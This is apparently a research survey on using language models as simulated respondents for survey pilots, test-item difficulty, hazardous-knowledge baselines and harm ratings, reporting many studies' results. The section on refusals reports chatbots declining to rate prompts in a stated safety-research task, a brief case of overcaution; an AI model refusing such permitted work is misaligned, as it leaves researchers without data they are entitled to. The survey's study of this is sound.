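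The study compared seven setups. One gave the model only the background facts, and its predictions were off by an average of 1.06 points on a five-point scale. The other six also used answers from the remaining 757 participants. The best of these summarised how answers varied with people's circumstances and had an average error of 0.99. The worst supplied the answers of the most similar participants and had an average error of 1.10, slightly higher than with the background facts alone.

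Only the first setup resembles a pilot of new questions, because the others need real answers to the same questions, from five people in one setup and hundreds in the rest. The human answers also existed before the model made its predictions, so the study lacks the protection that preregistration gave the Baltimore researchers.

Wang and colleagues consider an error of about one point good enough for planning tables, checking that answers vary and estimating how many respondents a survey needs, but not for estimating public opinion. That error is hard to judge because, for the pilot-testing stage, they don't compare it with the error from predicting the same answer for everyone. If people's answers were spread evenly over the five-point scale, predicting a 3 for everyone would give an average error of 1.2. If 40% of people chose 3, 20% each chose 2 and 4, and 10% each chose 1 and 5, the average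 error would be 0.8. Variance compression, the tendency of simulated answers to vary less than real ones, is also a reason for caution about using them to check that answers vary or to estimate how many respondents are needed.

The error in predicting individuals' answers also doesn't show whether the model put the questions in the right order. People with the same age, income and housing can answer very differently, so a model can predict individuals poorly even when its average for every question is correct. The Florida researchers could check the order without new data by ranking their 16 questions by predicted average and by actual average, then comparing the two rankings.

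## Estimating how hard a question is

A survey designer can often manage with the right order, but a test maker whose questions have correct answers usually also needs to know how hard each question is, because 15 out of 20 means something different on an easy test than on a hard one. Measuring difficulty takes many people. *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees* (Maeda, 2024) used an American English test in which an average of 3,161 pupils had tried each grammar question. Every pilot also shows unreleased questions to people who might pass them on.

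Education researchers have good reasons to want simulated students. They can also check the simulations unusually well, because many existing tests have data on how hard each question was for real students.

### From simulated answers to a difficulty

The researcher has several hundred simulated students take the draft test and marks their answers. This produces a table with a row for each student, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong. The researcher then fits an IRT model to the table, which means finding the student abilities and question difficulties that make those answers most probable. Most of these studies use the simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, which assumes all questions have the same discrimination. Finally, the researcher compares the simulated difficulties with the human ones.

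Besides the rank correlation, many of these studies report the root-mean-square error ("the error" below), which measures how far the estimated difficulties are from the human values. It is the square root of the average squared difference, so large mistakes count heavily.

A simulation can score perfectly on one measure and very badly on the other. Suppose three questions have human difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and simulated difficulties of −3, −2.5 and −2. The last two columns give an average student's chance of passing each question under the one-parameter model with discrimination set to 1.

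| Question | Human difficulty | Simulated difficulty | Real chance of passing | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | 73% | 95% |
| B | 0 | −2.5 | 50% | 92% |
| C | 1 | −2 | 27% | 88% |

The simulated figures put the questions in the correct order, so the rank correlation is 1. But they are off by about 2.5, which is more than the gap between the easiest and hardest questions. A test maker who relied on them would expect the average student to get 2.8 of the three questions right, when the real figure is 1.5. This error doesn't matter for dropping the hardest question, but it makes the simulated figures useless for setting a pass mark or writing two equally hard versions of an exam.

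Adding 2.5 to each simulated difficulty would correct the average but leave the questions only half as far apart as they should be. Doubling each simulated difficulty and adding 5 would correct them all, but the test maker would need human results on at least two questions to find that rule.

### Too able and too alike

Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, gave 20 college algebra questions to six language models, 150 times each, and compared the results with those of American undergraduates. The prompt contained the questions but no description of a student, so a model's answers varied between runs only because of randomness in how it generates text. Ability is measured on a scale where the students' average is 0.

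| Test-taker | Average ability | Standard deviation of ability | Rank correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.00 | 0.98 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
| Cohere Command R Plus | −0.40 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.54 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 2.67 |
| Llama 3 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 4.03 |
| Llama 2 | −1.81 | 0.44 | −0.07 | 1.37 |

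Roughly as in the three-question example, GPT-3.5 ranked the questions very well by difficulty but scaled its estimates poorly. Llama 2 had the smallest error of the six, but its estimates did not show which questions students find hard.

GPT-4's average ability matched the students' exactly, but its error was still 2.27, so excess ability can't be the only problem. Its runs were also too alike. In a human pilot, weak students fail some questions that most people pass, and those failures show how easy the questions are. Without weak students, the estimates become very unstable. Suppose 536 simulated students all have an ability of 0. If 530 of them pass a question, its estimated difficulty is −ln(530/6), or about −4.5. If 535 pass, it is −ln(535/1), or about −6.3. Just five more correct answers lower the estimate by almost two units, and if all 536 students pass, there is no finite estimate.

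Models have become much more capable since then. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from the US medical licensing exam, the SAT and a Cambridge English reading test. About three quarters of the medical questions were easy enough that at least 90% of the models answered them correctly. This was also true of 70% of the questions in the third that medical students found hardest. The researchers then treated the models as a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty by fitting a one-parameter item response model to their answers. These estimates had a rank correlation with the human difficulties of only 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics.

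The researchers also told the models to answer as a weak student, which typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the medical questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.9%. The prompts said little about what a weak student is like, because the researchers wanted to see how the models would interpret the phrase. The result is therefore strong evidence against short instructions such as "answer as a struggling student", but weaker evidence against detailed ones.

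Buhl (2025), in *The answer may vary*, found a similar pattern with 60 anaesthesiology questions. Buhl presented each question 100 times to five models and compared the results with those of doctors in specialist training. The doctors averaged 57%, and the models between 58% and 85%. How hard a question was for the models correlated weakly with how hard it was for the doctors in three models (0.28 to 0.29), and not at all in the two highest-scoring models. Two of the five models answered consistently across trials, so repeating the test added little information about them beyond a single run.

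A stronger model can be worse at reproducing human mistakes for several reasons. If it answers every question correctly, its answers provide no information about which questions are harder. Developers also train models to answer correctly, which works against an instruction to give wrong answers. The mistakes that remain may have different causes from a student's. A child who subtracts fractions wrongly may never have learned to borrow from the whole number, while a model may get the same question wrong because it misread the notation.

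Weaker models don't always simulate pupils better. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models with weaker mathematics tended to do so, and its best results did come from Google's Gemma models, which solved 56% to 83% of the questions. But Llama-3-8B solved 81% and its correlations with pupils' results were only 0.40 to 0.48, while Qwen3-4B solved 93% and reached 0.58 to 0.64. The Gemma models may have some other advantage.

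### Getting models to make students' mistakes

If one model's answers are too alike, an obvious remedy is to combine several models. Liu and colleagues matched each of 50 real students to the simulated test-taker whose answers were most similar, then drew 100 simulated test-takers from the models in the same proportions as the matches. The pool had a rank correlation of 0.86 and an error of 1.78, hardly different from GPT-3.5 alone. Fifty students had a correlation of 0.89 and an error of 0.55, though these figures look somewhat better than they should because the students' answers also helped determine the "true" difficulties. The pool also needed human answers to the same questions to set its proportions, so it could not have replaced the pilot.

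Another remedy is to ask one model to play students of different levels. Acquaye and colleagues did this with 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions for grades 4, 8 and 12 from NCES's national school test. They simulated classes of 300 students, with 25% at the "Below Basic" level, 35% at "Basic", 25% at "Proficient" and 15% at "Advanced". The model received the official description of each level. They averaged the results from three Gemma models and compared them with the percentage of real students who answered each question correctly. The rank correlations were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three grades, respectively.

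That is a good result on a large set of questions, but the researchers chose the three models that had done best on those same questions. A test maker with no human data wouldn't know which models to choose, and should probably expect something closer to the average of all ten, which gave 0.72, 0.70 and 0.74. The researchers had no human IRT difficulties for these questions, so they couldn't check whether the scale was right.

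Small changes to the prompt affected the results. In classes of 50 simulated by Gemma-2-9B, giving the pupils varied first names raised the linear correlation for grade 4 from 0.62 to 0.72, while giving them all the same name made almost no difference. Acquaye and colleagues don't know why, but the names may make the answers more varied or activate stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. Prompts may also not transfer between models. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) notes that in an earlier role-play study, each model generally needed its own prompt.

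The simulated pupils were much less realistic in how they got questions wrong. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model, while guessing would match a third of the time on questions with three wrong options. A test maker would have learned very little from them about whether a wrong option was too tempting.

A close match on the overall result can also hide large errors on individual questions. Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2026), in *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, had GPT-4 simulate 671 people taking a 30-question English reading test, with the same mix of language levels as the 671 real test-takers. When the prompt included a syllabus for each level, the average simulated pass rate was 55%, compared with 57% for the real test-takers. But the published pass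 rates for individual questions differ by 15 percentage points on average. On one question, 79% of real test-takers were right, compared with 34% of simulated ones, and on another the figures were 38% and 84%. GPT-4 seems to have treated later questions as harder. Its pass rates fell from about 85% on the first six questions to about 34% on the last eleven, a pattern the real pass rates did not follow.

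#### Training on students' answers

Training can make a model follow an assigned ability much more closely. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) started with thousands of real written answers that people or automated tests had scored. They first trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to produce a student's answer from the question and the student's ability. They then trained it on pairs of real answers to the same question, to prefer the one whose score was more likely, according to IRT, for a student of that ability. For a very weak student, this would usually mean preferring an answer that earned no marks to one that earned full marks. A second model then scored the simulated answers to new questions, and the researchers fitted an IRT model to the scores.

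On a reading test for grade 6, the correlation between the ability in the prompt and the score of the answer was 0.02 with prompting alone, 0.52 after training on real answers and 0.77 after training on preferences as well. The gains in estimating difficulty were smaller. These are the rank correlations with human difficulty:

| Method | 49 reading questions | 50 programming questions |
|---|---|---|
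| Prompting alone | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Training on real answers | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| SMART | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Using the difficulty of the most similar known questions | 0.52 | 0.24 |

For reading questions, a test maker could have estimated difficulty almost as well as SMART by looking up the most similar questions whose difficulty was already known, without simulating any respondents. SMART has a clearer advantage on programming questions, where similar wording is a poor guide to difficulty. Each set has about 50 questions, so chance could account for some of these differences.

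Maeda trained 61 copies of an older kind of language model on 396 grammar questions, one copy for each ability level from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1. On 70 new questions, the predicted chances of a correct answer correlated at 0.82 with the real chances. Part of this correlation probably comes from ability, since a strong student has a better chance than a weak one on nearly any question. Maeda concluded that the method was promising but less accurate than data from people.

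Both methods need thousands of real people's answers to earlier questions, although SMART was trained on only about 30 questions. A testing company has such answers, but the makers of a new benchmark usually don't. Less training data may not be enough. Quesen (2026), in *If AI struggles to simulate a struggling student*, trained a model on a few dozen student responses to reading questions and asked it to write at set levels of ability. At levels where students should rarely be able to cite evidence from the text, the model did so in 70% to 100% of its answers. Using such answers to estimate difficulty would make the questions look too easy. A larger model that was given examples and a marking guide, but no training, also failed to write convincing weak answers.

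#### Describing students skill by skill

The largest improvement came from a more specific prompt. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 15 fraction subtraction questions that 536 middle-school students had answered. Experts had broken the subject into five skills, such as simplifying fractions and borrowing from a whole number. Treating each skill as either present or absent gives 2⁵ = 32 possible student profiles. The prompt described one profile in words and asked the model to act as an experienced teacher and predict exactly what a student with that profile would write.

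These are the results for Gemini 3.0 Flash with its reasoning mode on, which improved the most of the eight setups:

| Prompt | Average ability | Standard deviation of ability | Rank correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 1.35 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 6.31 |
| Profiles, all 32 equally likely | −0.48 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Profiles, in the students' real proportions | 0.16 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
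| Real students | 0.00 | 1.00 | – | – |

Without profiles, the simulated students were too able and too alike. Adding profiles mostly corrected both problems. This works for fractions because a profile specifies which questions the model should get wrong, which the description "a weak student" does not. For example, subtracting 2 7/12 from 4 4/12 requires borrowing, because 7/12 is larger than 4/12. A student who can't borrow will fail this question and others like it but can still subtract 4/7 from 6/7.

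The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks in the table. The prompt without profiles asked 536 times for the answers of "a typical student", so nearly identical answers were to be expected. The last test used real proportions from the same 536 students whose results the model was meant to reproduce, and Zhou and colleagues describe that result as an upper bound. The profiles with equal chances needed no data from those students, so 0.86 is the more useful figure. There were only 15 questions. They have been public for decades, so memorization may have helped, although the model did badly on them without profiles.

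Profiles didn't help every model. For Qwen 3.5 27B, adding equally likely profiles lowered the rank correlation from 0.54 to 0.42, and its simulated students with all five skills performed only about as well as the average human. When told which skills a student lacked, Gemini 3.0 Flash did much better with reasoning on than off (0.86 compared with 0.54), perhaps because reasoning helps it work out what a missing skill implies for each question.

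Results are worse for discrimination, which depends on how success on a question differs between weak and strong students. None of Buhl's five models predicted the correlation between doctors' success on a question and their total score, a common measure of discrimination. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports similar trouble with reading comprehension tests. A simulated pilot could therefore rank questions reasonably well by difficulty and still keep ones that fail to separate strong students from weak ones.

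### Asking for the difficulty directly

A model can also estimate a question's difficulty by reading and rating it, as an examiner would. This takes much less compute than simulating hundreds of students, but the model's greater ability can still skew the estimate. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam from 1 to 10. All ten underestimated the difficulty, each by a nearly uniform amount. The gap was about 3 points for OpenAI's o3, or two units on the IRT scale, and about 1 point for most of the others.

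The best rank correlation was 0.37, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small Llama model had the lowest error, 1.40 points, but a rank correlation of only 0.10, because it rated most questions near the middle of the scale. Giving every question the average difficulty would have given an error of 1.19, lower than any model's. Brant and colleagues could correct much of the underestimate by adding a constant to each model's ratings, but they needed questions of known difficulty to calculate it.

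It may be easier for a model to say which of two questions is harder. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tried this on two American medical licensing exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. Each question went into at least 40 pairs. The models judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, and a pair counted as a draw if the two judgments conflicted. The researchers turned the results into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model:

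P(i is harder than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the estimated difficulties of the two questions. If they are equal, each question is equally likely to be judged harder, and if one is higher by 2, that question should be judged harder 88% of the time. Chess ratings work on the same principle. With 10 to 15 comparisons per question, most models reached about 95% of the accuracy they had with 40.

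Xiong and colleagues also had models answer the questions without playing students, and recorded how confident they were in each option. Combined with simple facts such as question length, comparisons had rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.45 with human difficulty on the two exams, while the models' answers had 0.38 and 0.40. Using both raised the correlations to 0.45 and 0.48, a gain small enough to be chance. A single direct rating from Claude Opus 5 did about as well, at 0.44 and 0.49. The best entry in a 2024 competition on the doctors' exam had reached 0.25.

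The mathematics results are the opposite. When Acquaye and colleagues directly asked models what percentage of pupils would answer each question correctly, the estimates had close to zero correlation with the questions' actual difficulty. Newer models might do better than the older ones they used, but the subject may matter too. Mathematics mistakes often follow from a missing skill, which a model can simulate. A doctor may miss a question about a rare disease because they haven't read about it, and that kind of gap may be harder to simulate.

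### Human baselines for hazardous knowledge

Safety tests of hazardous knowledge, such as the biology questions in WMDP, are the closest thing in AI safety to a medical exam. Their scores are hard to interpret without human results. A model's score of 60% could be higher than a trained biologist's or lower than that of a careful amateur with a search engine.

Test makers can compare a model with two groups of people, experts and non-experts. Experts' answers show whether the questions are answerable and the answer key is right, since a question that every expert "fails" probably has an error in it. Their average score also gives a baseline for the model. Non-experts' scores show how well people do without special training and, if they may use the internet, how much of the knowledge is already easy to find. The gap between the non-experts' score and the model's is a rough guide to how much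 the model might help someone without training, though answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing laboratory work.

Simulated respondents can rank the questions perfectly by difficulty and still give the wrong baseline, because a baseline depends on how many questions people get right. Suppose that on a test of 100 four-option questions, real non-experts score 35%, experts 75% and the model under test 60%. The model is 25 points ahead of the non-experts, which should worry its developers. If simulated non-experts are too able and score 70%, the same model will seem to know less than an ordinary member of the public, and its developers may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

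A model is likely to make this error if it is only instructed to act as if it lacks some knowledge. GPT-5's score on the medical exam fell by less than a percentage point when it played a weak student, and personas who had supposedly never heard of a product still rated it partly on information from the model's training. A weaker model would score lower, but there is no reason to expect its gaps in knowledge to match a layperson's.

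A model playing a non-expert might also exaggerate the person's ignorance. Someone who knows nothing and guesses will score about 25% on four-option questions. A test-taker can score far below that only by recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them, so a simulated non-expert that scores 5% is using knowledge it is supposed to lack. The model may also refuse to discuss a dangerous subject, and a refusal is not equivalent to a person's wrong answer. Even if the simulated score were a more plausible 30% or 35%, the team would have to test real people to find out whether it was right.

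Skill profiles might work better for experts than for non-experts. A team could describe a virologist who knows cell culture well and genetics less well, much as Zhou and colleagues described students. A layperson's profile would list every skill as missing, which doesn't determine what they would guess. Real non-experts eliminate silly options, remember things from the news and, if allowed to search, find some answers and misunderstand others. Nobody appears to have tested simulated experts or non-experts against real ones on such questions, so this comparison is an inference from school and medical exams.

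Models could still help a team decide which of several hundred draft questions an expert should review. Comparisons like those of Xiong and colleagues would rank the drafts roughly by difficulty. With a correlation of 0.45, about 32 of the 50 questions that a model ranked hardest out of 100 would actually be among the hardest 50, compared with 25 if the team chose at random. The models that made those comparisons can run on a team's own computers, which is important when the questions are sensitive.

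The baseline takes fewer people than a full pilot. Suppose 40 non-experts each answer 25 of the 100 questions, their average score is 35%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average is then accurate to within about 4 points, which is enough to show that a model at 60% is well ahead. The same 1,000 answers would give the pass rate of any single question only to within about 30 points. Experts are harder to recruit, but a team that can run only a little human testing can get a usable average from far fewer answers than it would need to estimate the difficulty of every question.

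## Predicting how people judge harm

Many safety items, unlike medical exam questions, have no answer key. Raters must judge whether a joke about a religion is harmful, or whether a chatbot should explain how to hide a drinking problem from an employer. Benchmark makers usually treat the average or majority rating as correct.

Raters disagree for different reasons. Some are careless or misunderstand the instructions. Some imagine different users, like the three people who rated the painkiller reply 1, 5 and 4. Others agree on all the facts but differ about how bad a reply is because they have different values. Better instructions reduce misunderstandings, and extra detail in an item can make clear who the user is, but rewriting can't remove disagreements about values.

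### Who disagrees, and about what

Averaging the ratings hides the differences between raters, so some researchers publish every rating together with facts about the person who gave it. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings that a large, demographically diverse group gave to conversations between people and chatbots. In one part of the dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations on a three-point scale. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.24 for these ratings. Gender, race, age and education predicted the ratings only weakly.

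Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) focused on borderline requests in *PluriHarms*. They had a DeepSeek model write eleven versions of each prompt in AIR-Bench 2024, from benign to clearly harmful, and chose 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred Americans then rated the harm of every chosen prompt, assuming that the chatbot would give a helpful and accurate response. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by asking about today's weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by asking how to traffic children across borders.

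People mostly agreed about clear cases. Three plainly harmful control prompts averaged 92 and three plainly benign ones averaged 7. They disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper middle of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in ratings they could explain. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved crime or harm to children, accounted for about 27%. Traits of the rater, including politics, education, values and empathy, accounted for about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

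These figures suggest that persona prompts can predict only a small part of the disagreement about harm. Even a language model that reproduced the exact effect of each trait on judgments of harm would probably miss most of the disagreement, because most of it is between people whose descriptions look alike.

The human ratings were also cheap. Participants earned $15 an hour and typically took 65 minutes, including a long questionnaire about their values, so the 15,000 usable ratings cost roughly $1,750 in wages. At that rate, the 1,500 ratings the team wants for its 60 pairs would cost less than $200, though each rating would take longer because raters would read a reply as well as a request.

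### Measuring the match with a group

Testing whether a model can stand in for a particular group of raters requires comparing whole sets of ratings, not just averages. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) made this comparison with 23 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It tested sociodemographic prompting, in which the prompt gives a rater's gender, age, race or education and asks the model to judge a text as that person would.

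The human raters judged the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets, all on five-point scales. The researchers left out the DICES safety ratings, which use a different scale and different age groups. Applying their results to harm ratings is therefore an inference. Of the three tasks, rating offensiveness is the closest to rating harm.

One of the comments was an angry remark about laws that tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was.

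| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of men at or below this rating | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of women at or below this rating | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gap between the shares | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The men's average is (2 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5, and the women's is (1 + 1 + 3 + 5) / 4 = 2.5, so a pilot that reported only averages would show no difference. The earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance) is the sum of the gaps in the last row, 0.50 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.0. It is the average number of steps each rating would have to move to turn one group's ratings into the other's. Here, two of the men's ratings would move from 2 to 1, one would stay at 3, and one would move from 3 to 5, for a total of four steps across four ratings.

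Occhipinti and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the largest possible distance, which is 4 on a five-point scale:

similarity = 1 − distance / 4 = 1 − 1.0 / 4 = 0.75

With four people in each group, a difference like this could easily be due to chance. Each text had only about six ratings on average, so the results are informative only because the researchers averaged over 7,210 texts.

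### Telling a model who the rater is

When the prompt didn't describe the rater, most models matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters, and all 23 matched college-educated raters best. They matched men and women about equally well. Among instruction-tuned models, the average similarity was 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters, which is about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale.

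Describing the rater to instruction-tuned models widened this gap when it should have reduced it, improving the match with White raters and worsening it with Black and Asian raters. The largest loss for any single trait was for Black raters judging offensiveness. Models told to answer as a Black rater scored 0.074 lower on similarity to these raters, or about 0.3 of a step, than models told nothing about the rater. For profiles of Black women, the loss was 0.087.

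The next table shows why. It gives the offensiveness results for instruction-tuned models, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Group | How far its average rating really differed from everyone's | How far the profile moved the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

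Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but models answering as Black raters exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet the models rated the comments as clearly more offensive when answering as women. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the less closely they matched human ratings (a correlation of −0.93).

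Higher politeness ratings helped because the models had started far too low, at 0.38 compared with a human average of 0.58. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. The profiles therefore seem to have shifted ratings up or down overall, which improved the match whenever the model had erred in the opposite direction.

Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, found a similar pattern when five models labelled tweets as sexist or not. All five agreed more with women than with men. GPT-4's agreement with men, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.325 without a persona, 0.336 with a male persona and higher still, at 0.360, with a female persona.

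Base models reacted differently in the September 2026 test. Describing the rater improved the match with people for 10 of the 11 models, and on average for every group, though these models had matched people less well without a description. Larger models matched people better overall, but describing the rater helped them no more than it helped small ones. The direction of the racial gap may also depend on the task. On opinion surveys, Lutz and colleagues found that simulated answers were closest to people's for Black personas and furthest for White ones.

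### Bias between groups and disagreement within them

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that under-representation of particular groups was not a substantial concern. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, then checked how often each label matched an individual rater's. The estimated probability of a match was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every demographic group. The models agreed somewhat more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters on one of the toxicity datasets.

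The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both took their offensiveness and politeness ratings from the POPQUORN dataset, and in both the models matched White raters somewhat better on those tasks. They differ mostly over whether a gap of that size matters. Brown and colleagues also didn't use persona prompts, so their result is no evidence that such prompts are safe. Their study offers some reassurance to a team that wants a rough average from a model without personas, but not to a team that wants to know what Black women think of its 60 pairs.

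In their data, disagreement among the human raters was by far the best predictor of a mismatch. This is partly arithmetic, because if half of the raters call a post toxic and half don't, any label will match exactly half of them. But it also means that a single label is least informative on the items where there is most to learn from a pilot.

Asking the model for a distribution of answers avoids the arithmetic, but items that people disagree on remain difficult to predict. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted the distribution of human answers in 20 datasets. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than spreading the answers evenly over the options scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.

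They also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people nearly all agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided, and on the most divided questions instruction tuning lowered the score. For a yes-or-no question, the effect would reverse at a split of roughly 75 to 25. A chatbot may therefore be good at predicting which pairs almost everyone finds harmless, but worse than its base model at predicting how people judge the pairs that divide them most.

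### Direct tests on safety ratings

A few researchers have compared simulated safety ratings with real people's. Xu and colleagues had four open models rate the DICES conversations using personas with the real raters' demographic traits. On a scale from 1 to 3, Llama-3.3-70B's ratings were off by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.83 if every conversation were given the average rating. Two of the other three models did worse than 0.83. The simulated ratings were generally no less accurate for small demographic groups than for large ones, which is some evidence against a strong racial bias on safety items.

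However, always guessing the average rating is an easier baseline to beat than it looks. If 70% of the ratings were 1 and 30% were 3, guessing the average of 1.6 would give an error of 0.84, while always guessing 1 would give an error of 0.60. Llama would still do better than that, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also doesn't show whether the personas improved the predictions. Xu and colleagues recommend using synthetic ratings sparingly on sensitive tasks and never as substitutes for real, diverse human judgments.

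Li and colleagues tested models on 50 of their 150 prompts and used the other 100 as examples. The table shows how far the predictions were, on average, from individual people's ratings.

| Basis for the prediction | Average error (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39 |
| WildGuard, a specialised safety classifier | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 with instructions only | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 with the average ratings of 100 other prompts | 25 |
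| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the person's values, inferred from their ratings | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 with the person's own ratings of 100 other prompts | 20 |

An error of 26 points could still come from a very good prediction of the average rating. If people's ratings of a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, even a perfect prediction of the average will differ from individual ratings by about 24 points on average. Predictions for individuals improved only when the model had that person's earlier ratings, and collecting 100 ratings from each person already amounts to running a pilot. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1 when given the same information.

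One direct test did find a benefit from demographic descriptions. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had a small Gemma model rate the safety of AI-generated images. Adding demographics to the prompt raised the rank correlation between its ratings and people's from almost zero (a Kendall's tau of 0.024) to a weak 0.23. The researchers call the improvement small and inconsistent, and the model did so poorly without demographics that it had plenty of room to improve.

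A single paper can use real human ratings as the standard of comparison in one experiment and simulated ones in another. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had four models with personas rate DICES conversations and used these ratings as imperfect supplements to real ones. In its experiments on another dataset, PRISM, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" ratings as well. Results based on simulated human ratings can show whether a statistical method works, but not how closely a model's judgments resemble people's.

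### Refusals and softened answers

A chatbot may refuse to rate harmful material. In the PluriHarms test, Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 11.3%, although the prompt explained that the task was safety research and required no harmful content. The GPT models and the other Claude models never refused. Qwen3-8B didn't refuse either, but it completed only 66% of its ratings, so a team should count all missing answers, not just refusals.

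Refusals would do more damage than the percentages suggest, because a model is probably most likely to refuse the worst items. Suppose it refuses 9 of the 60 pairs, which people would rate 4.6 on average, and accurately rates the other 51, which average 2.6. The simulated average is then 2.6 instead of the true 2.9, and most of the highest-rated pairs are missing from the ranking. Counting each refusal as a 5 would fill the gap, but it assumes that people would also consider the refused pairs too harmful to discuss.

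The team can see when a model refuses and switch to one that answers. It is harder to notice when a model gives a milder or more respectable answer than the person it is simulating would. Hu and colleagues found that on questions measuring manipulativeness or belief in conspiracy theories, even the best models often predicted people's answers less accurately than assuming an even spread across the options. Training against such views may explain this, though GPT-4.1 predicted answers on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism unusually well. In a harm pilot, the simulated sample might leave out people who find a cruel joke harmless or see nothing wrong with a small insurance fraud. Without them, a pair could look more harmful and less controversial than it is.

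Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, found that simulated raters agreed with one another about hate speech more than human raters did. Six people, three of them Muslims or immigrants to the UK and three researchers with a Western background, had labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.35. When Llama 2 took on personas modelled on these raters, the alpha was between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. The labels from one persona, a male Muslim migrant, most resembled those of two people from the Western group. Llama 2 is an old model, and the experiment can't separate the effect of safety training from the general tendency of simulated answers to vary too little.

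### When the benchmark tests a model's idea of harm

The 60 pairs will test automated judges, whose training shapes how they rate harm. If a language model also supplies the ratings, the benchmark partly measures whether the judges agree with that model.

Suppose people rate the painkiller reply 4.0 on average because it specifies a number of tablets. Simulated raters give it 2.5, because the model behind them has learned to treat factual medical information with a helpline number as good practice. One automated judge rates the reply 2.6 and another rates it 3.9. Measured against the simulated ratings, the first judge looks nearly perfect, although the second is much closer to the human average. A judge that makes the same error as the simulated raters therefore scores higher than it should, and shared errors are most likely when the judge and the simulated raters come from the same developer.

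Simulated ratings would do no harm if they matched people's, but the team can't find out whether they do without asking people.

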